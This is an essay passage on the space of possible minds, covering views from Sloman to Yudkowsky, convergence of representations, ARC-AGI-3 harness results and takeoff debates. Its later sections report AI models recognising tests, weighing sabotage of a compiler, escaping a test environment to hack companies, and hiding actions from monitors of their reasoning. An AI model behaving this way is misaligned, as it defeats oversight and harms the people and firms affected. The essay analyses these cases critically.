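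We could check that larger mind's conclusions one step at a time, but we could not grasp the whole idea at once, as it did. Writing the idea down would not help much, because we can take in only a little of the text at a time. So a difference in memory becomes, for practical purposes, a difference in kind when an idea can't be divided into parts that the smaller mind can summarise. Deutsch can still say that the remedy is more memory, but that memory would have to be inside the mind, and nobody yet knows how to add it.

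### Lessons from AlphaZero and from machine proofs

Chess programs that play better than people offer a more direct test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero played such positions better after training on examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation of the ideas, and tried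 new puzzles based on the same patterns.

All four players found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set, with gains of between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each player attempted only about a dozen puzzles per set, so the smallest gain was roughly one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so the gains may partly have come from learning the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. Still, it seems that people can learn at least some of what a machine discovered without them. We can't infer from the experiment how much they would fail to learn, because the researchers had already discarded the patterns that were hard for another machine to learn.

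Mathematicians have followed at least some of the proofs that machines wrote in 2026. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, answered a question about factorials that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote it as ordinary mathematics. It relies on a theorem from 1852, familiar to number theorists, about how often one carries a digit when adding two numbers. In February, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished research. OpenAI at first thought its answer to one of them was probably correct, but changed its mind after experts examined it. To find the flaw, the experts must have followed the argument reasonably well.

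These proofs are a fairly easy test, because language models learn mathematics from human writing and so tend to use human concepts. AlphaZero learned without human games to imitate, and a system that learned mathematics the same way, by inventing problems and proving theorems without reading human mathematics, might develop concepts that don't correspond to anything in our textbooks. Lean could verify its theorems, but mathematicians would still have to find out whether they could learn its concepts the way the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's.

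## How large the space of possible minds is

AlphaZero found chess ideas that were new to grandmasters, and a designed mind with wider interests might differ from us much more. How much more depends on what kinds of mind can exist. "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, proposed that researchers map these kinds. He wanted them to compare what different systems can do and how they do it, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without.

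### Sloman's map and Shanahan's

Sloman thought that the designs of minds often differ in jumps, so minds form neither two groups nor a smooth scale. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman (2010) asks researchers to study the requirements a mind has to meet, the designs that might meet them, and how the two are related. An insect facing a threat may have one circuit for fighting and another for fleeing, and act on whichever gives the stronger signal. An animal with a more elaborate design may imagine several sequences of actions and compare them before it moves. A person can also notice that she is getting nowhere with a problem and try something else. All three might escape the same predator, so their behaviour on one occasion would not reveal which design they had.

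Sloman has little patience with the question of which systems are conscious. A sleepwalker who gets dressed and opens a door must have seen the door handle, yet he is asleep, so "conscious" seems to cover several abilities that can occur separately. Sloman imagines a mathematician without a body who does nothing but look for proofs. It might feel something like relief when it repaired a flaw in a proof, but it would never have toothache. He would list the types of consciousness and emotion that its design allows, without asking further whether it is conscious.

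Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), he says the space includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* adds hybrids of living cells and technology.

Shanahan's map of possible minds, first published in 2016, plots human-likeness against capacity for consciousness. A brick is near zero on both and a person is high on both. He leaves the corner for highly conscious but hardly human-like minds empty and calls it the void of inscrutability. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) imagines something whose behaviour is as complex as a whole society's but makes no sense to anyone. He puts it next to the brick, rejecting the idea that it might be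 conscious in some way we could never detect. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that words such as "conscious" get their use from life among other people in a shared world, so they have no use for a thing we can't engage with at all.

In the same paper he finds a place for language models, at the very edge of the void. They are like us in their command of language but in other ways stranger than a bee or an octopus, which at least have bodies and share ancestors with us. A language model produces its answer one piece of a word at a time, for example, and its operators could stop it for a year between two pieces without changing the answer. A mouse running from a cat can't pause its brain. (Shanahan had the chatbots of early 2024 in mind, without tools or any memory of earlier conversations. Many systems have since acquired both.)

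The corner is empty because of Shanahan's view of how we use the word "conscious", so it doesn't rule out systems that are both very strange and very capable. He only declines to call such systems conscious. He admits that the diagram is philosophically problematic and rhetorical in purpose. With only two axes, it also leaves out most of what Sloman wanted to compare, such as how a system plans or whether it monitors its own thinking.

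### Minds as whole numbers

In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to treat the size of the space of possible minds mathematically. He assumes that every mind is a program that would behave intelligently in a suitable body, real or simulated. A program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind corresponds to a different whole number, though most whole numbers presumably don't correspond to a mind.

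He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. One can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this forever. The proof works if a single fact is enough to make a different mind, but then learning a telephone number would also make you a different mind. Even if infinitely many minds differ only in their favourite numbers, there could still be just one interesting kind of mind.

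In principle, a computer could list every mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds, but recognising them is difficult. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test, which makes it possible but would miss any mind that could not be recognised within the limit.

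The list also depends on what counts as a mind. Yampolskiy considers counting a universal Turing machine with only 22 instructions, which would be one of the smallest minds. That seems generous, since universal computation doesn't include the ability to learn.

He also argues that some minds must be beyond human understanding because they have more possible states than a human brain. This doesn't follow. By LeCun's figures, it takes 3.2×10^15 bits to describe a brain's synapses. A counter with 10^16 binary digits would have far more possible states than those synapses, but anyone who understands how a car's mileage counter works would understand it.

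### A dot on the map

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against generalising about AI because the space of possible minds is so large. He argued that all humans share the same brain design, so they occupy a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. "Artificial intelligence" can refer to almost anything outside that dot, and two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He therefore considered it a trick question to ask what AIs will want.

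He supported this by counting only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There could be about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, a number with 301 billion digits. Any one of them could disprove a claim that they all have some property, or prove a claim that at least one does. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, but concedes that we can still ask what most minds are like.

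The claim that humans share one design comes from evolutionary biology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, defend it at length, and Yudkowsky gives a simple version in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A complex mechanism needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose that a mechanism needs six genes and that people inherit each one independently of the others:

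| Share of people who have each gene | Share who have all six |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1 in 64 |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

A person with one copy of each of six rare genes would pass on all six to only one child in 64 if her partner had none of them. Natural selection can't favour a combination that reproduction keeps breaking up. Complex mechanisms therefore have to evolve a piece at a time, with each new gene spreading because it works well with genes that nearly everyone already has. By the time the mechanism is complete, almost the whole species has it.

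Tooby and Cosmides conclude that inherited differences between people are mostly differences of degree within the same mechanisms. They suspect that many of these differences are side effects of an arms race with parasites, which spread less easily among hosts whose chemistry varies. They also distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour we observe, because the same innate mechanisms can produce very different people in different circumstances.

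Yudkowsky allows for one exception, differences between the sexes, since neither sex can replace the other. Commenters on his essay added that selection can preserve several variants of a gene if each is an advantage only while it is rare. They also pointed out that a gene can spread before the gene it depends on becomes universal. If gene B helps only people with gene A, and a fifth of the population has A, then B's advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A, but B may still spread if it doesn't harm people without A.

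The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. Some defend a small territory, some accompany the territory holders and mate when they can, and some look like females and mate by stealth. In 2016 two teams of geneticists traced the difference to a stretch of chromosome, with about 125 genes, that is reversed in the second and third kinds. The reversed stretch hardly exchanges genes with the normal one, so its genes are inherited together and the arithmetic in the table doesn't apply to them. But nobody seems to have found a comparable block of genes that sorts people into different kinds of mind, apart from those that determine sex. So the biological claim holds up fairly well for humans, though we can't infer from it how large the rest of the space of possible minds is.

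### What the count leaves out

A claim with many chances to be false can still be true. There are infinitely many multiples of four, and all of them are even. A general claim is fragile when we have no reason for it, but we do have reasons for some claims about all minds. For example, no computable mind can predict every computable sequence, and no physical mind can send signals between its parts faster than light. Yudkowsky's warning applies best to claims based only on how a person would act in the machine's place.

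Strings of a trillion bits encode far fewer than 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds. Nearly all of the strings are noise, and a computer running one would do nothing of interest. Many of the rest encode the same mind as another string. Suppose a program for a mind takes up a billion bits and the computer ignores whatever comes after it. The remaining 999 billion bits can be anything, so the same mind appears in 2^999,000,000,000 of the strings. Programs that look quite different can also behave alike, just as two people can get the same sum by different methods.

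Humans are a dot on Yudkowsky's map if we count designs, but experience could write vastly more different settings into that one design than there are strings on the whole map. A trillion bits would hold the human genome more than 160 times over, but a full description of one brain's synapses would need about 3,200 trillion bits. A single brain therefore has 2^(3.2×10^15) possible settings, though most of them would be useless, as would most of the strings.

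### Possible, reachable and likely minds

The space may still be enormous without these duplicates and failures, but its size is a poor guide to what people will build. A commenter in MinibearRex's discussion thread *The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012) distinguished AIs that could exist from those people could practically invent in the near future. A mind is possible if neither logic nor physics rules it out. It is reachable if engineers could find and build it with the time and computing power they will have. It is likely if current methods tend to produce minds of that kind.

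Blind search would cover almost none of this space. Arbital's example has a billion yes-or-no choices. Testing a billion designs every second for a billion years would cover about 3×10^25 designs, which is fewer than the 2^85 possible combinations of just 85 such choices.

Engineers do much better because they can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. Backpropagation can set hundreds of billions of connection strengths this way, but it finds only designs that can be reached by small improvements, and it requires a way to measure errors. Unlike evolution, engineers can also discard a whole architecture and start again, so it makes sense that Sloman regards the space of artificial designs as larger and less constrained than the space of biological ones.

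A kind of mind can make up a tiny share of possible minds and still be very likely to be built. Hardly any arrangements of a handful of plastic and silicon are pocket calculators, but people wanted calculators and so made huge numbers of them. For the same reason, people are much more likely to build a mind that narrowly misses what they wanted than one with a design drawn at random.

The minds likely to be built at present are fairly similar. Most leading language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers train them first on enormous amounts of text, most of it written by humans, and then on tasks with answers that a computer or a person can check. Different companies use much of the same text and read one another's papers. This resemblance is partly due to habit and could disappear if a different method proved better.

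### Whether different learners see the same world

A deeper reason for likely minds to resemble one another may be that they learn about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different data and goals are converging on the same model of reality. A network turns each picture or sentence it receives into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation. The hypothesis is named after Plato, who imagined prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. On this hypothesis, pictures and text are like shadows of one world, and a good enough learner can work back from either to the same statistical model of that world.

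"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different neural networks may come to represent the world in similar ways. A representation that serves many tasks must satisfy many constraints at once, and fewer representations can do so. Larger networks can get closer to the best of these. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

The numbers one network uses to represent an input don't correspond to the numbers another uses, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network represented similarly. They took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. Then they found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Language models that predicted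 text better also agreed more with vision networks. The highest scores were about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement.

Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of network have something in common. But a score of 0.16 means they share fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

Some of the agreement may also come from human influence on the training data. Language models learn from text by people with human eyes and interests, and image models learn from photographs people chose to take. Networks that agree may have converged on how humans see and describe the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the apparent alignment may be accidental, because the number of possible chance correlations grows. It recommends judging representations by the tasks they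 support. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the comparison with Plato, arguing that the statistical structure of the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

Other researchers have extended the idea beyond pictures and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies it to networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. A demanding test for such networks is model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combination works, the second network can use what the first one represents, which matching neighbours don't prove. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and models are approaching the same picture of reality, larger and more capable models should match human brain activity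 more closely. But a close match could also arise because language models learn from text written by people.

Chess avoids this problem, because AlphaZero never studied a human game. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its network still represented many human chess concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces. This is good evidence that the same task can lead quite different learners to the same ideas. But the network also represented the ideas that Lisa Schut's team later taught to grandmasters, so the convergence was only partial, even in a small domain with fixed rules.

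Minds whose representations had converged completely could still differ greatly, for example in their goals. Two chess players could represent every position identically while one tried to win and the other tried to lose. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that have to do many things well. They see no reason why a program that predicts protein shapes should have much in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

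### First contact

Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, thinks that what a mind is optimised for matters more than its hardware. Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with intelligence of another kind. His main contrasts are these:

| | Animals | Language models |
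|---|---|---|
| What shapes them | Survival and reproduction, often in groups | Imitating human text, solving set tasks, pleasing users |
| Result of failing at a task | Possibly death | Usually a lower score |
| Learning | Continues through life | Connections stay fixed after training |
| Body | One, which the animal has to keep alive | None |

Karpathy uses the second contrast to explain why language models can be brilliant at one task and poor at another that seems easier. An animal can't have such gaps, he argues, because any of them might kill it. This is plausible for the dangers an animal regularly meets, but selection leaves large gaps elsewhere. Rats, for example, hardly learn to connect a taste with a shock. One of Karpathy's examples also has a simpler explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" partly because text reaches them in chunks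 that hide the spelling.

He accepts that the contact is "muddled", because the models were trained on things that humans made. A language model has never run from a predator, but it has processed many descriptions written by people who were afraid. Its training is unlike the evolution that shaped animals, but most of its training data came from humans, so it is hard to say how far it lies from the human dot. AlphaZero was an earlier and purer example of intelligence without animal origins, although it could only play board games.

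### One architecture, many minds

The space of possible minds is larger than the breadth of human learning can make it seem. One brain design can produce a violinist, a number theorist or a cook who knows how to make manioc safe, and if the brain is a universal learning machine, as Cannell believes, it could produce much more. But all of these people have the same architecture, and the variety of things it can learn doesn't rule out many other architectures.

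Even if the space of possible architectures is large, architecture may not account for most of the differences between minds. A surgeon has the same brain design as a hunter-gatherer who lived 20,000 years ago, but the surgeon's answers to questions about the circulation of the blood would be much closer to those of a language model trained on medical textbooks. On hunger, jealousy or the fear of falling, the surgeon would have far more in common with the hunter-gatherer, even though the language model could describe all three very well.

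## What each view predicts about designed minds

Someone who thinks the brain is close to a universal learner and someone who thinks it is a collection of evolved modules might expect quite different machines. Engineers have now built enough machines to check some of these expectations about how far a machine's abilities go, which tasks are hard for it, what values it acquires and how suddenly it improves.

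### Whether progress slows at human level

Neither view predicts that machines will plateau at human level, and chess programs show no sign of such a plateau. Deutsch holds that people can learn or understand anything, but he allows that other minds could be faster and have more memory, so a machine that caught up with us could still improve. Those who think natural selection set the limits of our range have even less reason to expect machines to stop at those limits.

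AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program of beginner strength to 1957, with a rating of about 800 on the Elo scale. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating passed the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. By 2020 the best program had 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year while they were crossing the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, so against the program of 2020 he could expect about 2 per cent. (These are rough comparisons. AI Impacts found no reliable source for the 1957 rating, and programs mostly earn their ratings by playing one another.)

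AI Impacts has compiled similar histories for Go, English draughts, StarCraft and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures:

| Task | Time to cross the human range | Further progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | At least 14 years |
| English draughts | 33 to 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Go | More than 30 years | At least 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | At least 2 years |
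| Sorting ImageNet pictures | 3 years, from untrained to trained human level | At least 5 years |

Progress in draughts ended in 2007 only because a program could then play perfectly, so the limit came from the game rather than from the human mind.

Yudkowsky claims that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If he is right, a machine should cross the human range quickly. Machines took three years to cross it for pictures, which fits his claim, but 49 years for chess, which doesn't seem to. He could reply that a beginner and Carlsen have nearly the same brain design and differ mostly in what they have learned, so practice widens the human range in chess just as it lengthened Steve Faloon's digit span. The width of the range in a skill is therefore a poor guide to how much human brains differ. It can also be hard to measure, since *AI Performance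 on Human Tasks* notes that people test some programs only against experts.

Systems that learn by copying people may still slow down once they equal the best of us, because they then have no better examples to copy. AlphaZero avoided this by learning from games against itself. Language models can also learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in subjects where only people can judge them.

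### Games without instructions

Programmers knew the rules of chess and Go in advance. The test ARC-AGI-3 instead presents small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent when it launched the test in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on the harness.

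A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the harness for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and it dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also play badly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on this measure, although people can solve all the games.

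Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses designed for the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, and asked them to report settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Under the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum improved its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. Under the Provider Adapter, the same change raised it only from 98.4 to 98.6 per cent. This suggests Astra's main difficulty under the Standard harness was memory, although scores so close to 100 leave little room for extra effort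 to help.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8. That is the right comparison between models, but the higher score seems more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

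The games assume only what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, an idea Chollet took from Elizabeth Spelke's work on infants. If Spelke is right, people start these games with innate systems for objects, numbers and shapes. Astra had to get the equivalent from its design and training, so doing well at them can't require an evolved module for objects.

It's less clear how much Astra learned during the games, because a system may have practised on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The games' designer thought this pattern was consistent with training on that type of puzzle.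 Although the result concerns Opus 5 rather than Astra, it's a reason to follow Chollet's definition of intelligence and consider a system's experience as well as its skill. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that closed puzzle worlds lack the complexity of the real one, and ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Why hard things can be easy for machines

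In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought that perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had hardly begun to. Chess is harder for us than perception because we have to work it out a step at a time, at perhaps ten bits a second, while a large part of the brain handles perception automatically.

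Goldfeder and colleagues take the paradox as a sign that human abilities are specialised for survival and only seem general to us. If that specialisation comes from evolved modules, machines without those modules should do worst at the tasks evolution best equipped us for.

Language is a problem for this prediction. Children learn to speak without lessons, and Chomsky regards language as the best example of an innate human faculty. By Moravec's reasoning, it should have been one of the last things machines mastered. Yet language models could write fluent prose years before a humanoid robot ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. Those who think the brain is a general learner attribute this to data, since the internet contains trillions of words of text and hardly any records of what muscles and skin feel during a run. The other side can answer that language models needed so much text because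 they lacked what children are born with. Both explanations may be right, since a learner with more built in can manage with less data.

The sprint record also shows that the paradox is now a less reliable guide, although a toddler crossing a messy room has a more varied task than a robot running on a track.

Present systems are uneven in ways that Moravec's explanation doesn't cover. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score the same overall on an index of many tests. But their hallucination rates, which measure how often they make things up, are 15 and 54 per cent respectively. The difference presumably comes from how the two companies trained them. It can't come from evolved modules, because both are large networks that learned mostly from human data. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*,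 Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls such systems "jagged AGI" because they outdo people in some areas and are unreliable in others.

Some of the unevenness depends on how we measure it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, while it was failing at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The contrast looked less strange once the software running the model on the games stopped erasing its reasoning. We also judge what counts as a gap by comparing it with our own abilities. A person who recognises thousands of faces but can't repeat ten digits would look very uneven if a computer were the standard.

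### Would a kind upbringing make a kind machine?

In 2008 Yudkowsky used the term "detached lever fallacy" for many people's hope that a machine raised with kindness would become kind, as children often do. The term describes someone who sees that pulling a lever makes a machine work, breaks off the lever, and expects it to do the same thing somewhere else. Kindness is the lever, and the rest of the machine is whatever natural selection put into children that makes them respond to kindness.

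Care alone does not determine how a chick responds to it. Reed warblers feed a common cuckoo chick as devotedly as their own, but the cuckoo chick pushes their eggs out of the nest.

Yudkowsky also argued that a response that depends on upbringing requires more built-in machinery than one that doesn't. A creature that is always trusting needs one disposition, while one that grows up trusting if treated well and wary if not needs two, plus a way to tell how it is being treated. If he is right, evidence that upbringing has a large effect on children is also evidence of complicated innate structure. The argument is persuasive for responses that evolution designed, but a general learner could acquire some conditional responses by noticing what works, as a dog does when it begs only from the relative who gives in.

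Cannell argued in 2015 that experience matters much more than design. In his view, a universal learner trained on the real world in a humanlike body would become a humanlike mind, so the best way to control an AI's character is to control its training. His theory still included innate rewards. He first proposed that infants' emotions lay on a single scale from happy to sad, but after a reader objected, he agreed that surprise and fear should be added.

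In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that most human values must be learned. Genes can make a baby dislike bitter tastes because signals from the tongue arrive along a fixed route, but they can't attach a reward directly to the idea of honesty, because neurons come to represent honesty only through learning, and their location may differ from person to person. Turner concluded that our values must come from fairly simple innate circuits and a lot of learning. If so, engineers wouldn't need to write out a complete list of human values, but they would still need the right simple circuits.

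Byrnes's steering subsystem is a proposal about what those circuits do. He agrees that people learn the concept of honesty, but thinks innate signals determine which concepts they come to care about. Asterisk reports that he expects hundreds or thousands of such signals, so the circuits may be individually simple but complicated as a set. The signals need some information about the world that doesn't depend on learning. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain, can supply it by detecting faces and threats before the cortex has learned what they are.

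There is some evidence for social signals of this kind. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase socialising when the mouse has company again. A machine without anything like these circuits could learn everything about loneliness and still have no reason to avoid it.

Suppose two robots with identical learning systems grow up in the same family. One gets a reward whenever someone near it is happy, and the other whenever its battery charges. Both would learn what makes people happy. The first would try to make people happy, while the second would do so only if happy people were more likely to plug it in. So Yudkowsky's point holds in a narrower form under Byrnes's theory. A machine needs something that makes people's welfare matter to it, though this doesn't have to be an evolved module for kindness.

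Language models show a third possibility, which neither side discussed much in 2015. They learn from text that records how people with the evolved machinery responded to kindness, so they can predict and reproduce the response without having the machinery. They can also reproduce the words of cruel people, so developers train them further to favour replies the developers approve of. This works well enough that ordinary users mostly get polite replies.

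It is harder to tell how such a model would behave when it matters most. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews Google's safety report on Argon and finds the model relatively well behaved by everyday measures. But Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In one case it decided against sabotaging a compiler, a program that translates code, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". That was the right decision, but a person who refused to cheat only because she feared becoming known for it would not strike us as honest. Still, a single sentence from a model may be poor evidence of why it acted.

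Engadget also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models escaped a testing environment and hacked three companies. Models like these can describe human values in detail, so ignorance of what people want seems unlikely to explain this behaviour. Training on human text evidently teaches a machine much of what people value but does less to make it act on those values.

### From chimpanzees to sudden gains

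Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans have built cities. Yudkowsky and others have used this contrast to argue that AI might improve very suddenly:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution to redesign a brain.
2. The human brain is about three times as large and has much the same structure.
3. The difference in what the two species can do is enormous.
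4. So a modest change to a mind's design can produce an enormous gain in ability.
5. Engineers can change designs much faster than evolution can.
6. So an AI could go from well below human ability to well above it in a short time.

Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than everyone else, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders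 and users.

Hanson also argued that a lead is harder to keep when competitors can copy. Farming and industry gave their inventors a less lopsided advantage than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to information leaking to others. An ape can't read a human's plans and adopt them, but AI companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that were improving them, which might not be true of a mind that redesigns itself.

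In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the fourth step. He argued that natural selection favoured whatever helped apes survive and breed, not the ability to do science or accumulate technology, so it could leave large, easy improvements in those abilities untouched for millions of years. Once such improvements began to help apes survive and breed, progress looked sudden. Engineers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find most of the easy improvements early and progress more smoothly.

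Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", by which he meant that the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades.

If the gap between humans and chimpanzees arose mainly because humans crossed a threshold in accumulating culture, the third step compares a single ape with a civilisation, not with a single human brain. Early humans presumably had brains much like ours for a very long time before anyone built a city. A language model gets a large share of human culture during training, so it won't repeat that jump. It may have a related advantage, because developers can copy a trained model exactly, while people never pass on everything they know to their children.

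Progress on ARC-AGI-3 seems to support both sides. Scores rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in under six months, which is far quicker than anything in chess. But a steady improvement can look sudden in a test like this. Imagine that solving a game takes ten correct inferences in a row:

| Chance of getting each inference right | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 78% | 8% |
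| 89% | 31% |
| 95% | 60% |

These invented figures roughly match the real scores, though the improvement in each inference gets smaller from row to row. The lead also passed between companies within weeks, as Hanson would have expected. But someone who needs ten correct inferences in a row gets no benefit if only the first nine are correct, so a jump in results can matter even if the reliability of each inference didn't jump.

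Neither theory of the brain settles how fast AI will improve. If intelligence requires many separate modules, progress might be slow because engineers have to build them one at a time, or it might be sudden because only the last one is missing. If intelligence requires a single general learner, progress might follow the steady growth of computing power, as Cannell expected in 2015 when he sided with Hanson, or it might jump if somebody discovers a much better learning procedure.

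### How Cannell's forecasts turned out

Cannell made his forecasts two years before the transformer existed, so they are a fairly demanding test of the universal-learner view:

| What Cannell expected in 2015 | What had happened by October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning procedures on parallel hardware would beat hand-built mental machinery | They dominate language, vision and most games | Right |
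| Successful designs would be very similar to the brain | Transformers owe little to neuroscience | Mostly wrong |
| General learners trained on human data would end up with human-like minds | Models share much of our knowledge but have different strengths and weaknesses | Partly right |
| AI would become general at about the time when networks matched the brain's computing power | Developers have the hardware, but experts disagree about whether AI is general | Undecided |
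| Developers could keep an AI unaware that it was in a simulated world, and read its thoughts in logs | Models often recognise tests, and their written reasoning is only a partial guide | Mostly wrong |

The first forecast is his most impressive success, since many researchers in 2015 still expected to need more hand-built structure. The failure of the second is more serious than it may seem, because he had reasoned that if the brain was a universal learner, its architecture was probably close to ideal. According to Asterisk, many AI researchers had stopped looking to the brain for designs by about 2020. Byrnes still expects them to return to more brain-like designs, because he doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence.

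Cannell estimated that one graphics processor could handle a network with 10 billion synapses. At that rate, matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 10,000 processors. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells these processors, said that 400,000 more were about to come online and that general AI had arrived. ARC Prize said that the evidence for general AI was lacking.

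The last row describes a safety plan more than a forecast. Cannell wanted to raise AIs in simulated worlds without computers, so they wouldn't know they were in a simulation. Developers instead trained AIs on the internet, which contains much about computers, AI and how researchers test it. Argon could worry about appearing in a research paper because it had learned what such papers contain. Cannell's proposal to log an AI's thoughts fared somewhat better, since people can usually read Argon's reasoning. However, Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often hide what it is doing from anyone monitoring this reasoning, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks.

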